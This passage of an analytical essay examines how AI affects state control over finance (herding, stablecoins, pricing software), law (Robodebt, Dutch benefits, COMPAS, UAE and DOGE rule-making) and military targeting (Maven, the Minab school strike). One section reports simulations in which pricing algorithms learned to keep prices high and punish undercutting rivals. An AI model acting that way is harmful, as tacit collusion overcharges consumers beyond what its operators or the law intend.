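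It is less clear whether AI traders would move together. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding, which means ignoring your own information to follow the market. Traders deal in an asset that may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. In the more complicated version, human finance professionals followed their own tips in 51% of decisions, while four language models did so in 97% and never herded.

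The lack of herding is not reassuring, because the models avoided it by missing information that made it profitable. In one round, the price was 62 after a run of mostly buying. A model reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its tip was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy on a good tip and sell on a bad one. It had ignored the earlier trades. Those trades raised the two values to 96 and 83, so buying was right either way.

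When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, the models herded 47% of the time and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15. A trading firm would presumably use this prompt. The models in the experiment are also old, and newer ones may find the profitable trade without being told to make optimal decisions. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned in 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Traders can also move together without herding. If their "private" information all comes from the same data supplier, they will buy and sell at the same moments even though each is sensibly acting on its own information.

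The consensus among central bankers at the ECB's conference in Portugal this summer was that AI could create problems they can't yet imagine, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). In November, the ECB's Cornelia Holthausen said that rapid advances in technology pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

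Public authorities have a poor understanding of AI in financial markets. Money and Banking's *On AI and financial stability* (2024) quotes a 2024 statement by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, that authorities have an even more limited view of AI at lightly regulated firms than elsewhere. Authorities can still set goals and use circuit breakers to halt trading, but a halt only gives them more time to respond.

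Central banks could save time by promising to lend automatically under conditions they publish in advance. As with the Taylor rule, people would set the terms and a machine would carry them out. But Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out that AI helps firms optimise against existing rules. If the central bank promises to buy bonds whenever prices fall by 5%, a fund's software will learn to take more risk, since the public will cover losses beyond that point. A central bank can avoid this problem by being unpredictable, but then it has to make decisions as fast as the market moves.

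### Private currencies and software that pays

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The issuer puts customers' money into bank deposits and short-term government debt, and earns interest on it. In November 2025 the ECB put the total value of stablecoins at more than $280 billion, nearly all of it tied to the dollar. That is a small amount compared with the trillions of dollars in American bank accounts.

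AI agents could increase demand for private currencies. An agent buying a single weather forecast for two cents can't reasonably use a card network that charges 30 cents per payment, but it can send a token for very little. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a standard called x402 that lets software pay for web services this way. Google released a standard that September that also covers cards and bank transfers, so agents don't have to use private money. But whoever configures the agent chooses its default payment method, and most users will probably never change it.

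Facebook's failed attempt to launch a private currency is the best evidence that states can stop one. In June 2019 the company announced Libra, a token that it and 27 partners planned to back with a basket of national currencies and offer to Facebook's more than two billion users. Unlike today's dollar tokens, Libra would have been a new unit of account, with private companies deciding what went into the basket. Finance ministers and central bankers objected almost immediately, and by October Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left. The remaining members gave up on making the basket their main product and renamed the project Diem. Although no legislature had banned it, American regulators made clear that it couldn't go ahead, and the members sold what was left in early 2022.

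The United States has since chosen to license private tokens under the *GENIUS Act*, which became law in July 2025. The act requires most issuers to get approval from a state or federal regulator and to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for each dollar of tokens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). If an issuer fails, token holders have first claim on the reserves and, according to the National Law Review, priority over other creditors for any shortfall. Issuers may not pay interest to holders, which makes tokens less attractive as substitutes for bank deposits.

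The Act also seems to reflect lessons from Libra. According to Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act*, certain public companies can't issue a stablecoin unless a committee of senior officials unanimously approves. The rule is aimed at companies whose main business isn't finance, which includes technology companies like Facebook.

Most of this hasn't taken effect. In June the main framework was still pending and due to take effect on 18 January 2027, according to CryptoSlate's *GENIUS Act Stablecoin Law Profile* (2026). But the law has already changed behaviour. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin from outside the United States, launched a separate American stablecoin through a regulated bank in January 2026, according to The Block's *What Is the GENIUS Act?* Once the rules apply, American authorities should pass all four parts of the test. They define what a token must be worth, see the issuer's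 disclosures, can act against an issuer that breaks the rules, and answer to Congress for how they use these powers.

Other countries are in a much worse position, because a dollar token threatens their currencies rather than the dollar. If people in a small country moved 30% of their savings into such tokens, a one-point rise in interest rates to slow inflation would affect only the remaining 70%. To get the same effect, the central bank would have to raise rates by about 1.4 points (1 ÷ 0.7), which would hurt everyone who still borrows in the local currency. US officials can set the token's terms, inspect the issuer or cancel the tokens, but the country's own central bank can't.

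European central banks are responding partly by competing. Their Pontes project, which they planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, connects private digital ledgers to the central banks' payment system, according to Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Prepares for Digital Transformation, Anticipating Impact of AI, Tokenized Finance* (2026). Banks that trade digital versions of bonds could then pay each other in central bank money instead of a private token. This helps with trades between financial firms but does little to stop shoppers, or their AI agents, from choosing dollars.

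### Prices and loans set by software

Central banks try to influence prices, but companies set them, increasingly with software that tracks demand and competitors and adjusts prices many times a day. This may make inflation respond faster to shocks, which is awkward for a central bank but hardly a loss of control. Software that learns to keep prices high is a more serious problem, because competition law is based on the assumption that companies have to agree with each other to do that.

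Software that tries out prices and remembers the results can learn, without any contact with a rival shop, that undercutting it can reduce profits. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $10, to 100 customers a day. If both charge $12, each sells 50 and earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $11.90, it gets all the customers and earns $190 that day. The next day its rival cuts too, both end up at $10.50, and each earns $25 a day from then on. After three days, the shop that cut its price first has made $240, compared with the $300 it would have made by staying at $12. In simulations by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, which Danielsson and Uthemann cite, pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish rivals that undercut them.

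Courts and regulators have dealt mainly with an easier case, in which rivals share a supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement that the two sides proposed in November 2025 bars the software from using rivals' current private data to set rents and requires any such data used to train its models to be at least a year old. That autumn, New York and California also passed laws against some uses of shared pricing software. But a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels hadn't broken antitrust law merely by each licensing the same pricing program. Companies whose algorithms separately learn to keep prices high would probably be even harder to prosecute. A legislature could forbid the high prices themselves, but it would have to define what the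 competitive price should have been.

Lending matters even more for money, because banks create most of it by making loans. A central bank that cuts interest rates in a recession relies on lenders to lend more. If the lenders' models all learn from the last recession that small builders are bad risks, lending to those builders may shrink despite the cut.

Similar models also hurt individuals. If ten banks each have a 50% chance of rejecting a borderline applicant and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is about 1 in 1,000. If they all buy the same score, that chance rises to 50%. No public official has decided that she shouldn't borrow, and each bank can defend its own decision.

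The law covers automated lending better than it covers independent pricing software. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever model they use. In July 2025 a student lender, Earnest, paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts that its automated lending had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In Europe the SCHUFA ruling already restricts automated credit scoring, and the AI Act's postponed rules will cover it too. Regulators also want somebody at the bank to be responsible. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026) reports that Ireland's central bank governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, said in October that directors need enough expertise to judge AI's limits, and that his concerns included dependence on outside suppliers. These measures protect applicants better than they protect monetary policy,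 since no regulator requires banks to use different models from one another.

### The powers that states keep

The usual reply to all these fears is that a state's control of money has always come from its power to collect taxes in its own currency, declare that currency legal tender, and create as much of it as a panic requires, rather than from forecasting or fast trading.

Taxes are a strong reason to expect national currencies to survive. Where the government takes 40% of national income in euros, everybody who owes tax needs euros, even if AI companies rather than workers come to pay most of the tax. But people can pay tax in one currency and save in another. Argentines have paid their taxes in pesos for decades while keeping much of their savings in dollars. Taxation keeps a currency in use, but it doesn't make people trust the currency enough for its interest rate to matter much.

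Legal tender status generally only obliges creditors to accept the currency for debts. In many countries, a shop or an AI agent can insist on another form of payment before making a sale.

The state's power to create money in a panic, as lender of last resort, is the hardest to replace. A private currency cannot displace the state's own if it needs the state to rescue it. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, the second-largest stablecoin. The token, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell below 90 cents and recovered after the American government announced that it would protect the bank's depositors.

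However, the same power to create money weakens a central bank when it faces fast markets. Investors know that it can always create the money to rescue them and that it can't let the whole system fail, so they can take risks that leave it no real choice but to step in. They couldn't exploit a central bank without that power in this way. Regulation before a panic, such as limits on borrowing, protects the central bank and doesn't depend on anyone acting faster than a machine.

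The reply therefore holds best for the United States and the euro area, which have currencies that people want and regulators that companies fear. It holds least well for small countries with a history of inflation, where people can easily switch to dollar tokens. It also doesn't address the problem with forecasts. Even if a central bank is the only source of legal tender and people reliably pay their taxes, its committee can still vote on numbers that nobody in the room can check. To avoid that, the bank would have to keep paying economists to run the older models, even in years when the software is right.

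## Law: AI in rule-making, administration and courts

A committee can set an interest rate in an afternoon, but many more people shape a law between its first draft and a judge's ruling on it. A government can keep control of the drafting and still lose control later, when officials and courts apply the law, which is how most people encounter it.

### Drafting laws

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed one of the first laws written by a chatbot. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. All 36 councillors voted for it, and he told them only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. They could have amended or rejected the text, as they could a lobbyist's draft, so it is hard to say what control they lost.

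Governments have announced much grander plans, most of them further from use. *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (Al Khawaldeh, April 2025) reported that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the United Arab Emirates would bring AI into every stage of lawmaking. A white paper followed in January 2026. It describes a "digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of all the country's legislation, regulations and case law (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). AI would search the copy for gaps and conflicts, draft new laws for people to review, and track whether those laws worked.

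Nineteen months after the announcement, the government was still building the system. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a November speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary general, who hopes to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists next year. She said it is meant to shorten the process of issuing a law by up to 70%. The country already has an AI adviser to its cabinet, which it launched in September (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

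A parliamentary democracy would lose more than the Emirates from a 70% cut in the time it takes to make a law. Suppose a bill takes 300 days, of which ministry lawyers spend 100 on drafting and the public and parliament spend 200 on consultation and debate. Even instant drafting would save only a third of the time, so saving 210 days would mean removing at least 110 days of consultation and debate, which is when the opposition finds out what is in the bill. The Emirates have less debate to lose because their Federal National Council mainly advises, and the rulers appoint half its members. Faster drafting there would strengthen political control with little effect on democratic control, which is already very limited.

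The companies involved are also not a clear case of private firms displacing the state. The government wrote the white paper with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, a company in the G42 group, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE unveils first regulatory intelligence whitepaper in Davos* (2026). G42's chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser, so relying on Presight may shift power within the ruling family but is unlikely to shift it away from the family.

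The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports in December that a federal decree-law bars AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires human review of AI-generated decisions. Yet in her November speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, adding that the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and to object. Such an agent could comply with the decree if an official signs off on a batch of licences it has prepared, but then the decree may change very little. Its effect depends largely on what counts as review, and the country still wants agents to take on half of government work within two years.

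### Cutting rules in Washington

American agencies have gone further in practice, mainly using AI to remove rules rather than write them. In 2025 DOGE built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark roughly half for deletion by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. Five lawyers checking those sections over ten working days would have had about 22 minutes for each.

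HUD (2026) tells staff in training slides that they are "in full control" of which regulations stay or go. They are to review a spreadsheet of recommendations, edit or comment where needed, and submit it. Staff therefore kept formal authority over every section, but according to FedScoop, a source familiar with the tool said its default assumption was that rules should go. The goal in one set of instructions was to eliminate any provision that "may represent potential overreach" or that imposes unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress has legislated.

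Voters had elected a president who promised deregulation, so his appointees were entitled to set that goal. But many of these rules carry out statutes that Congress passed, and "may represent potential overreach" is a very low standard. If staff accept most of the recommendations, Congress loses some control too, because a rule it asked for can disappear without anyone seriously considering why it was there.

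Courts can still check the use of AI to repeal rules. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts. It held that an agency must justify removing a rule much as it must justify making one. A software recommendation by itself would be a poor justification. DOGE said that repeals would go through the usual process of published proposals and public comment, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System*. However, in April 2025 the president had told agencies to skip that process, where the law allowed, when repealing rules they considered unlawful.

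AI is also changing the comment stage. According to the slides, software will analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes and sort them into arguments, and staff will choose which arguments belong in the final rule. This could be better than leaving comments unread, but software can also write comments. In 2017, before ChatGPT existed, the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. If software writes the comments and other software summarises them, the agency may learn very little about what the public thinks.

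Some agencies also want AI to write new rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. By the anniversary, agencies had repealed far fewer rules than DOGE had planned. DOGE's tool could recommend repeals far faster than agencies could carry them out, partly because repeal procedures are slow.

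### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and said it would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella did not formally take office. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the presidential decree gave Rama himself responsibility for the system, so a human officeholder remained accountable for it.

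After the initial excitement, DW found that Diella was still giving simple answers to users of the government's online services portal. By August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development, but software offers limited protection against corruption if the people who configure it can be bribed.

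In October 2026 the start date was unclear. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that the economy minister had promised AI in procurement that autumn, while the government's own account, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gave autumn of the following year. In November Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and was "being prepared" to help with specifications and bids. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* states that humans will still make the decisions, but 24 Orë's *Rama*, published the same month, reports that he aims for procurement to be done entirely through AI.

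Rama also said that the share of tenders Albania awarded by direct negotiation, without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He is a prime minister describing his own record, but if the figures are roughly right, ordinary reforms brought the big improvement before Diella started work, which makes the AI minister look less necessary.

### Robodebt

The worst documented failures happened in administration, where officials apply the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme started in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If this didn't match what recipients had reported, they had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, or the government would claim a debt.

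A simplified example shows the mistake. A woman receives unemployment benefits for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

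The law required officials to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not meet this requirement. A royal commission later found that the cabinet had approved the scheme without learning of the problem. Officials had previously compared tax records with benefit claims, but checked the discrepancies by hand. Automation raised the number of letters from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

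People objected almost at once, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal or change its method. Rulings at that level were unpublished, so others with the same problem couldn't cite them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the scheme that year, but his report didn't resolve whether it was legal.

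Victoria Legal Aid finally forced the government to respond by bringing test cases in the Federal Court. In the first, the department cancelled the woman's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide. The second was brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid.

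By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It agreed to refunds in 2020 and to A$112 million in compensation soon after. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She had heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts. In September 2025, nearly six years after the concession, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

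### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards childcare, and they cover the rest. From the mid-2000s, its tax authority reclaimed a family's benefit for the whole year if the parents couldn't document part of the cost or hadn't paid all of their own share. If childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, the authority could demand the full €9,000 back from parents who had paid only €2,500 of their €3,000 share. Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused an ordinary repayment plan to parents they decided had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

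After criminal gangs defrauded the Dutch benefits system in 2013, ministers and members of parliament pressed for a crackdown. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials would check, and not having Dutch nationality counted as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority later called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because the parents used the same childminding agency.

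For a long time, the courts did not help either. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, repeatedly agreed that the law required the tax authority to reclaim everything. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. Two years later it admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that it was treating parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament saw it only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also criticised the treatment of some 230 parents. The parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws applied the pressure that eventually worked. A parliamentary inquiry reported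 an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the March 2021 election.

At the time, the usual estimate was that 26,000 parents were affected. More than 60,000 have since applied for redress, and the state has recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The cost runs to billions of euros. The strict rule was in force for well over a decade, and compensating its victims has taken more than five years.

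Neither case involved anything like today's AI. Robodebt used simple division to average income. The Dutch risk model learned from past cases, but it only selected files, and people then applied the ruinous rule. So these cases can't show that language models would treat claimants worse. A modern model that had read the Australian statute might well have flagged averaging as unlawful, though the department's lawyers had already done so. The cases do show that an elected government can apply an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people for years, and that its own experts may be unable to stop it.

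AI could make errors harder to correct by making them harder to demonstrate. Anyone who had changed jobs could see the flaw in averaging once it was explained. If a model had inferred the debt from 300 features of Deanna Amato's life, her lawyers would have needed statisticians, and probably the supplier's cooperation, to show that the calculation was flawed.

### Judges and arbitrators

Judges, who are supposed to correct such errors, also use software. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept the formula secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a calculation he wasn't allowed to see. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score. It allowed courts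 to keep using COMPAS as long as the score wasn't decisive and came with written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how the program treated minorities.

This safeguard was weak because a judge who reads that the program's weighting of factors is secret still cannot check whether that weighting is sound. The Dutch court that ruled on a fraud detection system in 2020, described below, dealt with secrecy quite differently.

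Since then, judges have started using general-purpose chatbots. The Pakistani trial described earlier suggests that an assistant can speed up courts when judges get proper training. In the United States, two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 over errors such as invented quotations. They later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity in one case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the two cases had spotted the mistakes. Opposing sides in court have reason to look for errors, which gives some protection that a benefits office lacks, but many people in court have no lawyer to help them find mistakes.

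Most rules on judges' use of AI rely on personal responsibility. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, advises against it for legal research and analysis, and makes judges responsible for everything issued in their name. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them. The EU has postponed its stricter requirements for AI in courts until December 2027. These rules do not enable outsiders to find out how much of a particular judgment came from AI.

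Arbitration has gone further, because the parties can agree on who decides. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. It analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, can change and must sign. Builders who want a quick decision on an unpaid invoice give up little by choosing this. The same arrangement would be harder to defend for consumers and employees, who often agree to arbitration in contracts they haven't read. In 2025 a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it.

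### Law that people can't follow

Kulveit and colleagues fear that law will become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. Under the Emirati plan, the government aims to keep revising laws as it measures their effects, which makes this fear less hypothetical. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects clients to face "faster, more data‑driven regulatory shifts". Suppose 200 rules apply to an importer. If the government revises each rule once every ten years, the importer has to learn about 20 changes a year, which a trade association's newsletter can cover. If it revises each rule every year, there are nearly four changes a week, and the importer will need software to keep up. As a principle, though, the white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of speed.

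Optimists argue that most people can't use the law now. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A chatbot that explains eviction notices at any hour would improve on that even if it were only fairly good, but it may also give false information. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. A tenant without a lawyer is even less likely to catch such an error.

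Both sides can be right, because a law that is easy to obey can still be hard to control. Even if AI advisers made a 20,000-page tax code easy to obey, voters and legislators would still have trouble telling whether the code does what they asked for. If they also rely on AI to judge that, their control depends on someone having checked its answer.

### Is AI beyond the reach of law?

A more radical argument holds that the law can't govern AI at all. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, describes two stages. In the first, "venture legalism", companies use legal powers and loopholes to build AI and profit from it. When they copy books from the internet to train a model, authors may call it theft and the companies may call it lawful, but both sides agree that it is either legal or illegal. In the second stage, the trained system reasons and acts independently of its programmers. Because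 a machine isn't a legal person, has no intentions in the legal sense and doesn't fear punishment, Veitch argues that its actions are neither legal nor illegal but "a-legal", a term he takes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl.

The horse example supports the opposing view. A horse can't understand the law, but if it kicks a neighbour's child, the law may well make its owner pay. Law has governed ships, dogs and explosives for centuries by giving duties to the people who own or use them. A benefits agency that relies on an AI system is in the same position as the horse's owner. If the system wrongly cuts off a payment, a court can ask whether the agency had legal grounds for its decision without deciding what the system intended.

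Veitch's argument is stronger when nobody is in the owner's position. He cites software agents that run on blockchains, across computers in many countries, and can hold and spend their own money. If the person who launched one is anonymous, a court may find nobody to give orders to. Such agents could become a serious problem for financial regulators and the police, but they have little to do with how a state makes its own decisions, because a ministry can't be anonymous.

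Veitch also makes an older argument, independent of AI, that law often authorises arbitrary power instead of restraining it. His main example is that until the 1990s a husband in England could rape his wife without committing a crime. The Dutch affair supports him. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the law required taking back a family's entire benefit over a small shortfall. Courts that are expected to control AI may likewise decide that a cruel system is lawful. But Veitch goes too far when he concludes that real change would mean giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property and individual rights. The Council of State changed its reading of the Dutch rule without any such sacrifice.

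Katyal (2026), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts can extend their existing powers to AI. American courts usually defer to elected legislatures, but they scrutinize more closely laws that burden minorities who can't protect themselves through politics. This idea comes from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, and John Hart Ely later developed it into a theory. Katyal sees a similar problem in AI. Minorities may be missing from the data or appear in it mainly as suspects, and a private supplier may have designed the system without public debate. She therefore proposes a form of judicial review, by courts or similar bodies, that would examine such systems and recommend against those that entrench inequality.

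Her best evidence is a case about due process, the right to notice of a decision and a fair chance to contest it. A 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had received $130,000 a year from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. After a contractor began using a secret algorithm, the woman's funding fell by 45% to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in her family home. The court found that the contractor had given no "ascertainable standards" and no explanation of the woman's result. It did not need to examine the algorithm to reach this conclusion, because the state couldn't explain the cut.

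This approach would also work against a much more advanced system, provided that courts insist on an explanation that can be tested. A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, including a wrong one, so a stated reason alone would not show that the decision was right. Katyal acknowledges that the approach is limited because constitutional duties mostly bind governments rather than private companies, discrimination is hard to prove when nobody intended it, and people may never discover that an algorithm has harmed them.

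Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, suggests treating AI models as something like judges. A model extends patterns in its training data to a new question, much as a judge extends past cases to a new one. When precedent allows several answers, a judge turns to principles such as fairness, and developers train their models to do something similar. AI developers could learn from legal theorists, who have spent a century studying how to bind powerful interpreters to rules that others wrote. The comparison is limited because a company chooses its model's principles, whereas a judge holds office under a constitution, publishes her reasons and can be overruled.

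### The wait for a court

The Dutch judgment on SyRI shows that a court can stop a system without first requiring evidence that it harmed many people. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies combine data on things like work, taxes, benefits, property and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. It had a legal basis from 2014, and cities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Human rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to reveal the risk model, so neither the people it flagged nor the court could check it. The court treated this secrecy as a reason to end the system, whereas the Wisconsin court had responded to secrecy by requiring a warning.

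The state didn't appeal the ruling, but parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI". This is how political control is meant to work, with elected politicians trying again after a court strikes down a measure, though they may repeat the mistake.

Courts and inquiries therefore did stop unlawful systems, which counts against Veitch's claim that law has lost control. But SyRI's legal basis had been in force for six years, Robodebt had run for more than four, and the Dutch benefits rule had applied for over a decade. These are also only the cases where a challenge succeeded. A system that wrongly takes €40 a month from people who never complain may still be running, and no one knows how many such systems exist.

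Much of the delay came from legal and administrative practice rather than technology. Australian officials dropped individual debts when people challenged them but kept using the same method for everyone else. The tribunal's rulings stayed private, and the claimants who lost most were the least able to afford a lawyer. Governments could fix much of this without understanding AI any better, by publishing such rulings, letting groups sue over a whole system, and suspending collection while a case is pending. If Australia had paused all debts based on income averaging after Carney's ruling in March 2017, it could have spared people more than two and a half years of unlawful demands.

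Finding the fault before anyone loses money would be better still. In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had worked for years to make it fair and had adjusted it after early tests showed bias against migrants. But in the live pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and was little better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city dropped it before relying on it, without anyone having to sue.

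## Military force: AI in targeting and command

Any check on the use of force has to work before the weapon lands, because nobody can reverse a missile strike the way Australia could refund the money it had unlawfully taken from welfare claimants. AI is shortening the time available for such checks.

### From a political decision to a strike

In the United States, the president orders military action, with or without a vote of Congress. Senior officials and commanders then set rules of engagement, which state whom forces may attack, in what circumstances and with whose approval. Intelligence staff look for targets that fit those rules and record them in a database. An authorized officer approves each target, usually after lawyers have checked it and planners have estimated how many civilians might die. A crew then attacks, and analysts study the damage to decide whether to strike again.

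AI now does much of the work between setting the rules of engagement and carrying out an attack. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask it for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target it suggests which unit should attack, from where and with which munitions, and the commander can order the strike from the same screen. It then processes the damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, though the Pentagon later barred the company in a dispute over military uses of its AI.

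Some of this speed does not reduce anyone's control. An American general credits AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Choosing whom to attack is different because a person is supposed to judge each case.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That day a cruise missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other counts exceed 170. US officials have told reporters that the missile was American.

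The building had once been part of a military base. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But that tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff used seven-year-old images to review the site several times and did not update its entry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that information about the school was public, and that more recent satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the building was a military target.

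Accounts differ on what part AI played in the strike. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Yet officials told the New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology, and Semafor's sources also blame people. O'Connor cites later press reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

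Most of these statements could be true together. An officer with a paper map and the same database would also have mistaken the school for a naval building. But a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day will act on more outdated database entries before anyone corrects them. Human error has also killed many civilians without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

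The public doesn't know whether Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it or played no part. It also doesn't know who approved the strike, how long they spent on it or whether they had seen any warning.

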